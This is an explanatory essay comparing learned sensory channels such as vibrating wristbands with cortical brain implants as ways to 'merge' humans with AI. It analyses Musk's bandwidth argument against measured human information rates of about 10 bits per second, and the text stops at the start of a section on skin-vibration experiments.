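# Merging Humans with AI: Learned Sensory Channels or Direct Brain Interfaces

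## What the two routes are and what merging means

Merging with AI means linking a person to an AI so closely that the AI works as an extension of the person, as a hand or an eye does. Supporters propose this because they worry about people falling behind machines. Machines already send and receive data far faster than people do, and if they also come to reason better, people may have little left to contribute and no practical way to steer what the machines do. Elon Musk has argued for a closer link between brains and computers since at least 2016, and he co-founded Neuralink, a company that implants electrodes in the brain, partly to build one.

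The link could take either of two routes. A peripheral channel carries signals into or out of the nervous system through organs such as the skin, ears, eyes or muscles. For example, a wristband can turn sound into vibrations that the wearer has to learn to interpret. A cortical interface bypasses those organs and records from or stimulates the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, who teaches at Stanford and founded the wristband company Neosensory, argues for the peripheral channel. He maintains that the brain can make sense of almost any signal that reaches it, and that much of what people imagine doing with surgery therefore doesn't require it.

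Brain-computer interface (BCI) is an umbrella term for systems that link brain activity to a computer. In *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (2025), Eagleman included even electrodes that rest on the scalp, though he noted that they pick up little detail from outside the skull.

### Bits, codes and plasticity

Much of the argument depends on amounts of information, measured in bits. A bit is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Learning which of eight equally likely doors hides a prize provides three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. A message the listener could already predict with certainty provides none.

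The raw data rate of a device is the number of bits per second that it records or delivers, whether or not anyone can use them. The information rate is the number of bits per second that reach a person and change what that person perceives, decides or does. A television may deliver millions of bits per second to a viewer who only wants to know which of two evenly matched teams won, which is one bit of information.

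The neural code is the way patterns of nerve-cell activity stand for sensations, intentions or words. For example, if a nerve fibre in the fingertip fires 20 times a second under a light touch and 80 times a second under a firm one, its firing rate stands for pressure. Most of the code is much harder to read. As Eagleman explained in 2025, nearly a hundred billion cells each send tiny signals tens or hundreds of times a second, and nobody can say in general how those signals add up to moving an arm or craving pistachios.

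Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change its connections and responses with experience. In *Rewiring the Brain w/ David Eagleman*, a 2020 interview with the podcast host Luke Robert Mason, Eagleman gave an everyday example. He said that learning Mason's face and name changed the physical structure of his brain, which allows him to remember them.

### What the word "merging" covers

In February 2017 Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that he expected a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence. The World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017) reports that he described the connection between a person's brain and "the digital extension of yourself", while Fortune (2017), quoting CNBC, gives the phrase as "the digital version of yourself". An extension does what its owner directs, whereas a version might act in the owner's place.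 The case for merging as a way to stay relevant depends on the digital part being an extension, which is the sense used here.

Musk treats merging as a matter of degree. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that people are already cyborgs because their phones and computers form a "tertiary compute layer" on top of the brain. On this view, a phone already merges its user with a computer, but over a very slow connection. The quotation comes from Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*, an anonymous compilation whose editors say they copy from the official transcript.

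Eagleman told Mason that people come to treat as part of themselves anything that they get data from or can control with their movements. He predicted that someone driving a robot on the Moon would recoil when a stranger kicked it. Even a bicycle passes this test, as he has said elsewhere, but a bicycle does not choose its own route, and an AI system may. Since either condition is enough, a person could merge with an AI in this sense, feeling its activity as vividly as a limb, and still have no means of directing it.

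### Musk's argument

Musk was making this argument before Neuralink became public. Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes him in 2016 saying that people are "currently bandwidth limited" and that a high-bandwidth interface to the brain is a priority. In Dubai a year later, he said the issue was mostly bandwidth, "particularly output". *Cyborg Future?*, Space.com's report on the talk, says he contrasted a computer that sends out a trillion bits per second with a person limited to typing speed. ITPro's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive* puts the human figure at 10 bits per second.

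Musk said the interface would solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017). The control problem is how people can make a system more capable than themselves do what they want, and the usefulness problem is what people will still be good for. In an interview with Axios, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he illustrated the fear behind this by recalling that once one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world. He also said that symbiosis with AI would spread intelligence widely and prevent a monopoly on it. When Neuralink showed its device to the public in July 2019, he repeated the goal of symbiosis and described the merger as optional.

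Musk gave the fullest version in his 2024 conversation with Fridman. He predicted that an AI that communicates at terabits per second would grow bored with people who manage a few bits per second. "It's like talking to a tree," he said, as Ma reported in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (2024). PC Gamer adds that the idea came to him while he was thinking about AI safety. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying in the same conversation that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, and that a much higher output rate would "better align collective human will with AI". Asked what a superintelligence would want people for, he suggested they might be "a source of will".

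Set out as premises, with one that he leaves unspoken, the argument runs:

1. People send information out at a few bits per second, and output limits them more than input does.
2. AI systems can communicate at up to about a trillion bits per second.
3. People on so slow a link cannot tell an AI what they want quickly or fully enough to guide it, and have little to offer it.
4. The slowness lies in the link (fingers, tongue, voice), and the brain behind it holds a great deal more that a faster link could carry.
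5. A cortical interface can provide that faster link, at a risk that healthy people would accept.

The conclusion is that a high-bandwidth cortical interface would keep people useful to advanced AI and in the loop. People are in the loop when they can receive, understand and act on information in time to change what an AI system does.

The human figures of 10 bits per second and less than one bit per second are compatible, because the first is a rate during activity and the second is an average over the whole day. Someone who produced 10 bits per second for two hours and nothing for the rest of the day would average about 0.8 bits per second over the 24 hours. Musk's figure of a trillion bits per second is a more serious problem, because it is a raw data rate, the traffic a machine can send down a cable, and he compares it with a human information rate. He does not say how many of those bits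 would change a decision at either end of the cable.

The third premise, about guiding an AI, also has two readings. If people need to come close to the machine's speed, the project looks hopeless, since an interface that multiplied 10 bits per second by a thousand would still leave them 100 million times slower than a machine running at a trillion bits per second. If they need only enough bandwidth to state their wishes clearly, the target is much lower, though nobody has said what it is. Musk's remark about the will of the tree fits the second reading, and his remarks about terabits fit the first.

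The argument depends most on its unstated fourth premise. If the brain decides what to say or do no faster than the mouth and hands can express it, a faster output channel would go mostly unused. Musk himself treats the fifth premise as a promise for later. Ma reports him saying that repairing damaged neurons comes first, and that augmenting healthy people could follow once thousands of patients have lived with implants for years and the risk has proved low.

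### Eagleman's argument

In Eagleman's account, the brain is shut inside the skull and receives the same kind of signal from the eyes, ears, nose and skin. These signals are electrochemical spikes, the brief pulses that nerve cells send one another. "And it's all the same currency on the inside," he told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2020 interview, *David Eagleman on Tapping Into the Livewired Brain*. He regards the cortex as general-purpose tissue that takes its job from whatever input arrives. His main evidence is an MIT experiment, published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of ferrets into what would normally have become auditory cortex. The region took on the properties of visual cortex, and the animals could do visual tasks with it. He also cites experiments in which sighted people wore blindfolds in a brain scanner. Within about an hour, their visual cortex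 had begun to show small responses to sound and touch.

On this account, an unfamiliar signal gains its meaning through correlation. A deaf person wearing Eagleman's wristband repeatedly sees a dog's mouth move and feels a buzz at the same instant. On the first day, the wearer consciously works out what the buzz means. After some weeks or months, Eagleman says, the wearer simply hears a bark and looks round for the dog. Delivering information that belongs to one sense through another is called sensory substitution. According to Eagleman's website, the hardware began as a vest with vibrating motors stitched into it, which his team later shrank to fit the wrist. He and his colleagues have also fed the wristband pressure and angle readings from a prosthetic leg, so that the wearer can tell where the foot is without watching it. In a test at Google's offices, blind participants wore the vest,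 and the vibrations told them where other people were standing or walking, including behind them.

The argument in premises:

1. Every sense organ sends the brain the same kind of signal, electrochemical spikes.
2. No region of the cortex belongs permanently to one sense; each takes its function from the input it receives.
3. The brain finds the meaning of a signal by correlating it with other signals, with the person's own actions and with reward.
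4. Skin, ears and eyes have enough spare capacity to carry useful new signals alongside their ordinary work.

Conclusion: with practice, people can learn any data stream that correlates with the world, through a peripheral channel and without surgery.

Eagleman offers this as an account of how brains learn and as the basis for a line of medical and sensory devices, not as a plan for keeping up with AI.

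Eagleman overstates his claim about the cortex. He told Carroll that a neuroscientist looking at living cortex through a magical microscope could not tell a visual region from an auditory one. Anatomists have distinguished cortical areas by their layers of cells for more than a century, and the primary visual cortex has a pale stripe visible to the naked eye. The ferret experiments show that input shapes function to a remarkable extent, but not that any patch of adult cortex will take on any job. Eagleman himself gives reasons for caution. He says children who lose half the brain to surgery do well if the operation comes before about age six or seven. A child who misses the early window for language never catches up, and when a listener asked whether data through the wrist could make up for it, Eagleman thought it was probably too late.

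Eagleman's account of learning implies other limits. The brain changes when a signal surprises it. Eagleman has normal hearing and has worn the wristband for a long time, but he reports that it changes little for him because his ears already deliver the same information. Psychologists call this effect blocking. A wristband that repeats what its wearer already reads on a screen would therefore probably teach the brain very little. Facts that mean nothing to the learner do not stick either. So "any data stream" means any stream that gives people information they care about and cannot get more easily elsewhere.

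He relies on his fourth premise without defending it, as Musk does with his. A few vibrating motors can convey a dog's bark, but how much more they can convey has to be measured. It can't be inferred from the fact that neural spikes are all alike.

Eagleman is less opposed to implants than he appears in the debate. He told Mason that a wristband costing a few hundred dollars could do much of what people hope for in getting data into the brain, but added, "For anything very specific, you actually need to get into the brain." His examples were Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and treatment-resistant depression, where doctors need to change how a circuit behaves. He does not expect healthy people to get implants, because surgeons will not risk infection or a death on the operating table so that someone can text faster. He also suspects that in thirty years electrodes will look like the wrong approach,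 and imagined swallowing a capsule of some 100 billion tiny robots that would enter the neurons and send out data. He counts cochlear and retinal implants, which stimulate the ear and the eye electrically, as support for his own side, because people learn to use them even though they do not behave quite like the natural organs.

### Where the signal enters, and who adapts

Disputes between the two camps often conflate two questions. The first is whether the device connects to the nervous system at one of the body's organs or at the cortex. The second is whether the user's brain or the engineers do the work of adapting. The brain adapts when it learns through training what an arbitrary signal means, which makes that signal a learned code. Engineers adapt the device by writing software that decodes the neural activity a person already produces, or by designing biomimetic stimulation, which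 copies the activity that a natural sensation would cause.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations. The table is an analytic device, and real systems often straddle its columns.

| | The brain learns a code | Engineers decode or copy one |
|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Vibrating wristband: sound becomes patterns on the skin, and the wearer learns them | Muscle-signal wristband: software reads electrical activity in the forearm and turns it into computer commands |
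| **Cortex** | Arbitrary cortical stimulation: pulses stand for something the brain has never sensed, and the user learns what | Speech implant: software turns cortical activity into words on a screen or a synthetic voice |

The least familiar cell is arbitrary cortical stimulation. Eagleman's example is a rat that learned to do tasks guided by infrared light, using signals sent to its cortex from an infrared detector. The rat needed electrodes, as Musk's camp would expect, and had to learn an arbitrary signal, as Eagleman's would. An implant and a learned code can therefore be parts of the same system.

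The body route can also involve surgery on a peripheral channel. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs the implant company Science Corporation, described to Eagleman in 2025 a chip two millimetres square that surgeons place under the retina. Glasses project the scene onto the chip by laser, and the chip stimulates cells that survive after the eye's light-sensing cells have died. Hodak targets the retina because the optic nerve already provides a connection of about 1.5 million cells, and he argues that restoring sight gets much harder anywhere beyond that nerve. He also hopes to give the brain a new connection by grafting living neurons that would grow into it, in effect a thirteenth cranial nerve with a computer at the far end. The grafted cells would enter the brain but no metal or electronics would, so it is hard to say which row of the table they belong in.

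The columns also overlap. When a paralysed person moves a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, engineers adjust the decoding software a great deal, but Eagleman told Carroll that the user does most of the work, by discovering how to think so that the fingers close properly. He thinks the engineers' half of the job is close to impossible today when the aim is to transfer knowledge rather than control movement. When Carroll raised the film fantasy of downloading the skill of flying a helicopter, Eagleman replied that one pilot might understand the machine by comparing it to motorcycles and another by comparing it to horses. An engineer would therefore first have to map the individual brain, perhaps by presenting 500,000 scenarios and recording the response to each. He estimated that this was perhaps a thousand years away.

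### Input and output

The table doesn't show whether information flows into or out of a person, and this is where the two advocates mostly fail to address each other's arguments. Both examples in the left-hand column send information in, and both in the right-hand column take it out, but neither approach is limited to that direction. Engineers design the input in biomimetic stimulation, and the monkeys Eagleman describes learned to produce an output when they learned to work a robotic third arm from the motor cortex.

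Musk's complaint is chiefly about getting information out of the brain, while Eagleman's devices send it in. When Carroll asked whether sending information in was easier than getting it out, Eagleman said that he had "put all my chips" on inexpensive, non-invasive ways of sending it in, and added, "Getting it out is the hard part." He remarked that the eyes already do an excellent job for reading Wikipedia. He shares some of Musk's impatience with speech, and described language to Mason as a very low-bandwidth channel between people.

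So a successful vibrating wristband would not refute Musk's premise about slow output, and a very fast speech implant would not count against Eagleman, who never claimed that skin could do that job. An output implant competes with peripheral devices that also handle output, such as the muscle-signal wristband. For people who can see and hear, cortical stimulation has to work better than their own eyes.

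Output covers at least two tasks of very different difficulty. Eagleman regards movement as the easy one. Researchers put electrodes in an animal's motor cortex, and the animal learns to control a robotic arm by watching it and by trial and error, much as a baby learns to speak by babbling. Reading thoughts is much harder. Eagleman says no one knows which of the 86 billion neurons a device would have to monitor, or whether it would also need the state of their connections, which are 10,000 times as numerous, or even of the genes inside each cell. Musk hopes people could convey what they want, and it is not obvious which of these tasks that resembles more. Moving a cursor faster helps someone who already knows what to say, but working out what to say also takes time. One estimate puts the whole process, from perceiving to deciding to acting, at only about 10 bits per second.

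## How much information a person can take in and act on

The estimate of 10 bits per second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. It matters to both camps because it puts the bottleneck between people and machines inside the person, where neither a wristband nor an electrode can widen it. It also contradicts Musk's unstated premise that the brain holds much more than the fingers and voice can convey.

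### The typist and the cube solver

Zheng and Meister treat a person as a link that takes in information through the senses and puts it out as actions. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister framed the measurement as how many different things a person could do in the next second. A fast typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in that second, and picking out one of them takes about ten yes-or-no questions, or 10 bits.

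The formal version starts from the set A of actions a person might take in the next second and the probability p(a) of each. An observer's uncertainty about what the person will do is the entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is highest when all the actions are equally likely, and it is zero when the observer can predict the action with certainty. Some of this uncertainty has nothing to do with the task. A typist may take 91 or 92 milliseconds over a keystroke, and the text comes out the same. Zheng and Meister subtract this kind of variation as noise:

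I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the task and everything the person has done so far, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty an observer who knows C still has about A. In a flawless performance H(A|C) is zero, so all of the entropy H(A) counts as information.

Their main example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If the keyboard had 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits and the typist would be working at 50 bits per second. But English is predictable, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about 1 bit. The typist is therefore working at about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on that predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random characters.

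Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that slow fingers do not explain the low rates at which people process information. In this sport, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so identifying the one he held required about 65 bits. That is 11.8 bits per second, during a phase in which his hands had little to do. Blindfolded solvers also tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning. If hand speed were the limit, turning would take much longer than looking.

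Cherry also had to memorise what he saw, but that may not be what slowed him down. Speed Cards competitors are no slower, even though they have to remember the order of a shuffled deck for five minutes. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the 2018 record holder, who studied one for 12.74 seconds, took in about 18 bits per second.

### The full range, and a rule for converting words to bits

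The typist's calculation gives a simple conversion. Multiplying words per minute by five characters and 1 bit, then dividing by 60 seconds, is the same as dividing by 12:

bits per second = words per minute ÷ 12

At 5 bits per word, 120 words a minute is 10 bits per second. A study of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second (The New York Times, 2024). People read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

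Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities, from experiments of the 1950s to recent video-game records.

| Activity | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 | Digits recalled correctly |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 | Choice among equally likely lights |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | Possible placements of each piece |
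| Typing English | 10 | 1 bit per character |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 | 1 bit per keystroke or click |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 | Speed and accuracy of the movement |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | Possible arrangements |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 1 bit per character |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | Possible orders |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 1 bit per letter the eyes cover |
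| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | Choice among 1,000 nouns |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Information in the sounds of speech |

The table mixes different ways of measuring entropy, so its rows are not all comparable. It lists speech at 39 bits per second and listening at 13. The speech figure comes from a study of recordings that left in much of the redundancy of language, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate is lower. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) separates the two measures, giving about 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words.

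Estimates of reading speed have a similar problem. Zheng and Meister divided the number of letters the eyes cover while resting on one spot (7 to 9) by the time they rest there (200 to 250 milliseconds), which gives 28 to 45 letters a second. By the conversion rule this is 336 to 540 words a minute, well above the 238 that Xie and Alanwar report. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gives 190 bits per second for reading at about four words a second, because it counts every character as eight bits. The conversion rule gives 20 bits per second for the same reader. The rule treats all text as ordinary English, so it will be somewhat wrong for a poem or a tax form, but it allows a fair comparison between a typist, a reader and an implant that produces sentences.

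The figures for object recognition and Tetris also need care. In the object recognition test, most viewers named two drawings from a display that lasted half a second. Choosing two nouns from a vocabulary of 1,000 is about 20 bits, so the rate is 40 bits per second. Viewers may well have kept processing the pictures after they vanished, in which case the true rate is lower. The Tetris figure looks like an arithmetic error. Zheng and Meister assume 36 equally likely placements for each piece, or about 5 bits, and three or four pieces a second, which gives between 15 and 21 bits per second. They seem to have multiplied the placements by the speed before taking the logarithm.

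Neither correction changes the overall conclusion. Zheng and Meister consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, and Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as about 5 to 20 bits per second. Other researchers give higher figures, and Xie and Alanwar cite one estimate of 52 bits per second for cognition. A limit of 50 bits per second would still be far below the rates Musk talks about.

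### A hundred million to one

Zheng and Meister compare the 10 bits per second with what the senses can deliver. A cone, the type of light-sensing cell people use in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. They round this to a billion and divide by 10 to get about 100 million bits arriving for each bit a person uses, a ratio they call the sifting number.

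This ratio compares a capacity with an achieved rate. The billion is the most bits per second that the cones could carry under ideal light, and the 10 is what people reach in real tasks. Musk's comparison of machine traffic with human typing has the same mismatch, but Zheng and Meister know about theirs and want neuroscientists to explain the filtering. The ratio also depends on where in the eye one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each fired 50 times a second at 2 bits a spike, the nerve would carry 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar describe an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up to the human eye from recordings of guinea pig retinas, which would make the ratio a million to one.

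The other senses also have far more capacity than people use. Xie and Alanwar cite figures from the 1980s of a million bits per second for touch and 100,000 for hearing, and note that nobody has produced a modern estimate for touch as a whole. At the level of the nerves, these figures support Eagleman's assumption that the skin and ears have spare capacity, but they don't show how much of an unfamiliar signal a wearer could learn to understand.

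### The chain rule

A signal passes through three stages on its way from a machine to a decision. A device delivers it, the brain reads it (which takes training if the signal is a learned code), and the person then thinks about what it means. On the way out, the person decides on something, a keyboard or an implant carries the decision, and a computer reads the result. No stage can restore information that an earlier stage has lost. So:

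end-to-end rate ≤ the lowest of (device, reading of the signal, cognition)

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of the data-processing inequality that applies to instructing an AI. A designer sends the AI a message of k bits to convey what they want. The message can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so it holds at most k bits of information, and the AI cannot learn more about the designer's wishes than it learns about the message. An AI that gets a 100-bit instruction therefore learns at most 100 bits about what the designer wants.

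The table below applies the chain rule to a few cases, with cognition set at 10 bits per second. The typists' speeds are real, but the other device and reading figures are invented for illustration.

| Case | Device | Reading of the signal | Cognition | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed person with a blink switch | 1 | over 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| The same person with a better device | 8 | over 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
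| Average typist | 4 | over 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Expert typist | 10 | over 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert typist with a very fast implant | 1,000 | over 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Wristband, code partly learned | 100 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Wristband with ten times the capacity | 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Original wristband after more practice | 100 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

A faster device makes the paralysed person eight times faster and could more than double the average typist's speed, but it doesn't help the expert typist. The wristband wearer also gains nothing from extra motors, but doubles the rate by practising. However, if cognition can handle 20 bits per second, the expert typist could go twice as fast with the implant, and making the implant a thousand times faster would add nothing more.

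The chain rule limits only information that passes through every stage. An AI that already knows a lot about its user can do a lot with a short message, because most of what it needs doesn't have to pass through the link. The proof about the designer assumes that the AI learns about the designer's wishes only from the message, which would not be true of an assistant with years of its user's emails.

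### What a healthy person would have to beat

For a person who can see, hear and speak, a new input channel, through the skin or straight into the cortex, has to carry more than about 20 bits per second to deliver text faster than reading. A new output channel has to be faster than speech. For the speed of speech, Zheng and Meister use the 160 words a minute recommended for narrating a lesson, which is about 13 bits per second. When someone cannot talk aloud, as in a library or a meeting, the new channel only has to be faster than typing, which averages about 4 bits per second.

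A person given a new sensory channel probably could not use its full capacity on top of that of the eyes and ears. Zheng and Meister argue that the senses work in parallel but that thought handles one thing at a time. At a party, for example, the ears pick up a dozen conversations but the listener follows one. If they are right, a wristband that buzzed to convey market prices during a phone call would take attention from the call.

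A signal from a new sense can still be worth having if it carries more useful information than whatever it displaces. Meister told The Transmitter that a driver's eyes keep moving between the mirrors and the speedometer, and that each needs a different 10 bits. A buzz warning of a lorry in the blind spot carries very little information, but it may matter more than anything else the driver could attend to at that moment. On Zheng and Meister's figures, the best case for a new sense is that it improves people's choice of what to attend to.

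Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express. They think people feel this because any one of about a thousand thoughts could come to them in the next second, and they mistake this for having all of them at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and that he could do as well with a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory whom they thank in their paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

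Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about patients. They say a BCI only has to carry a few bits per second in either direction, which generally does not require "drilling holes in the user's head". For a blind person, a computer could describe the scene aloud instead of feeding raw images into a damaged eye, an approach they judge to have failed after decades of effort. A paralysed person could steer an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands and let the machine work out the movements. These proposals assume that the patient can hear and speak, as Zheng and Meister say most paralysed people can. They do not help people who cannot speak, who have the strongest reason to want an implant.

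### Bostrom's argument from the retina

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument about input in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a very large amount of brain tissue, the visual cortex, specialises in interpreting them. Even if engineers found an easy way to send more data into the brain, people would think and learn hardly any faster unless all the tissue that interprets the data also improved.

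In terms of the chain rule, Bostrom's point is about reading the signal. Neither a cortical implant nor a wristband adds a second visual cortex to interpret what it sends, so his argument counts against both as ways to make a sighted person think or learn faster. It has less force for someone who is blind. The retina's 10 million bits per second can't be used equally well for every kind of data, because the visual system is suited to images. A page of print fills the eye with detail, but the reader takes in only about 20 bits per second. Data shown as a picture, such as a map or a graph, makes much better use of the eye, so an engineer who wants to send more to sighted people could start with a better display.

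### The implant maker's reply

The most detailed reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that builds cortical implants and therefore has a commercial interest in the answer. Angle begins *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* by conceding that the senses already take in gigabits per second, so more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster. He also jokes that if human behaviour runs at under 100 bits per second, an interface with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything that person wants to do through a 1959 telephone modem.

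His technical objection is that reading a slow decision from the brain can still require a fast recording. A police speed camera takes a high-resolution photograph of a car, although the billing department needs only the characters on the licence plate, at eight bits each. A camera with eight pixels could not read the plate. Similarly, a decision that carries 10 bits per second is hidden in the activity of a great many neurons, and a cheap headband with electrodes on the scalp will not recover it.

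Extra electrodes can help even when the device already carries far more than 10 bits per second, because they give the software a clearer signal to read. This qualifies the table above, which treats the device and the reading of its signal as separate. Extra electrodes matter less for healthy people. When they speak, the brain has already turned its activity into a finished sentence and the voice delivers it, so software doesn't need to decode the sentence from brain signals.

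Angle also argues that the 10 bits per second leave out most of what moving a body involves. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits per second, using 14 major joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second. The calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, but real joints move smoothly and together, so a description that used those regularities would be much shorter. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the motion the person chose. Angle presents it as a description, whereas Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, a shorter piece for a general audience, lists 465 bits per second as what motor control needs. It adds that a pianist who reads music while listening and pedalling far exceeds 10 bits per second, but gives no calculation.

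Angle's strongest objection is that giving people the same information doesn't give them the same experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. By Zheng and Meister's count, each picture carries one bit. A blind and paralysed player could get that bit from a voice that announces a cat, answer "left", and let a robot throw the ball. The player would get the same score but lose most of the fun. Angle thinks few sighted people would swap their eyes for a narrator, or permanently hand control of their bodies to an AI, and he sees no reason to expect disabled people to accept this either.

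This criticism of the advice to patients is right. Zheng and Meister measure how well someone performs a task, and a person may want to see a grandchild's face for reasons that have nothing to do with a task. But the criticism does not support Musk's argument, which is about keeping up with machines and steering them. Angle more or less says so when he writes that, judged purely by tasks, today's implants already carry enough data for people to live through robots.

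### Movement without thinking

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister's estimate left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found their argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

Sauerbrei's point is partly about which task is measured. The corrections a person's legs make on uneven ground are noise if the task is walking to a shop, but information if the task is staying upright. A designer of artificial legs should therefore plan for much more than 10 bits per second, and Eagleman's wristband for people with a prosthetic leg may work partly without deliberate thought. But Sauerbrei agrees with Zheng and Meister about deliberate acts, such as telling an AI what one wants.

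Zheng and Meister considered another version of the objection, in which the senses write large amounts of information into the brain without the person noticing. They looked at kittens raised in surroundings with only vertical stripes, whose visual cortex reorganised itself. The kittens would normally have seen edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but now saw only a range of about 40 degrees, so they could have learned at most log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from the change. Eagleman cites rewired cortex as evidence, but a large change in the brain can reflect very little information. Zheng and Meister allow that some unconscious route with a higher rate could exist, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed one.

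### Whether thought runs faster inside

All these measurements come from people who perceived with natural senses and answered with natural bodies, and none directly measures a thought that a person never expressed. This gap matters a great deal for Musk. The closest to such a measurement is Zheng and Meister's example of the game Twenty Questions. If a good guesser usually wins, the thinker picked from about a million possible things in a few seconds, which is 10 bits per second or less. But the game only measures the final choice of the thinker, who may have had other ideas before making it.

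In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes that the size of any faster inner stream of plans or meanings "remains an empirical question". He doubts that it is many times faster, but offers his reasoning only as an intuition. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet their main brain rhythms run at similar frequencies. One possible reason is that muscles work at about the same speed in every mammal, and the brain has to keep time with them. A brain that evolved to run a body would have had little use for plans that arrived a thousand times faster than the body could carry them out.

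Zheng and Meister cannot say what causes the limit, which also leaves some room for doubt. A single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and the prefrontal cortex, which handles decisions, has about a billion neurons. They find no convincing proposal for why these neurons cannot follow several trains of thought at once, and they suggest that researchers may have underestimated what this region does by studying it mostly with very simple tasks. The limit appears in many kinds of behaviour, but without a known mechanism it is a weaker basis for predicting what a new kind of interface would do. It is still much better evidence than the feeling of having a lot to say, which is the only support Musk's premise has had so far.

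### Jiang's three levels of bandwidth

Jiang thinks much of the disagreement comes from using the word "bandwidth" for three different quantities. Interface capacity is how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate, which depends on things like electrode count and sampling rate. Decodable neural information is how much a system can reliably distinguish in that activity. The third is how much a person actually uses, or expresses and stands behind as their own.

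Suppose an implant has 1,000 electrodes and samples each one 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample. Its interface capacity is 200 million bits per second. If the software can tell twice a second which of eight movements the user is preparing, the decodable information is 6 bits per second. If the user calls off half of those movements before making them, they express about 3 bits per second. Adding electrodes raises the interface capacity but does not make the user decide faster. It may also raise the decodable information, and Jiang agrees with Angle that recovering a slow signal from noisy brain activity can take an enormous amount of recording.

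A good enough implant could also decode much more than the person means to express, such as a word they considered and rejected, or irritation they would rather keep private. Decoding thousands of bits per second from someone's cortex would not be enough to show that Musk was right about a faster inner stream. To show that, the user would have to deliberately send new and unpredictable content at that speed, and recognise it afterwards as what they had meant.

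Jiang expects better interfaces to help a lot at first, when an implant bypasses an injury or saves the effort of moving, and to help less as the remaining delay becomes the time people take to form and confirm an intention. He applies the same reasoning to input. Stimulation might help someone learn the piano faster, but a pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to fit the learner's hands, muscles and habits, so the learner would still have to practise. He leaves open whether a device could one day write plain facts into the brain.

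## Experiments on learning new signals through the skin and ears

Eagleman's claim is about how the brain reads a signal, the stage between the device and the decision. He told the podcaster Kent Bye, in Voices of VR's *Turning Your Torso Into an Ear*, that the brain "doesn't know and it doesn't care" where its data come from, though he placed the idea "in the realm of hypothesis". An experiment can test it by recording how much people understand after a known amount of practice and how quickly they take in the signal once they understand it, but few experiments record both.

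### Nine motors on the lower back

Eagleman's laboratory made the most direct attempt to estimate how much information the skin can take in. Novich and Eagleman (2015), in *Using space and time to encode vibrotactile information*, strapped nine small vibrating motors to the lower backs of ten people, in a three-by-three grid about five centimetres across. They chose the lower back because people are poor at telling nearby touches apart there, so an estimate made there should be low for the rest of the body.

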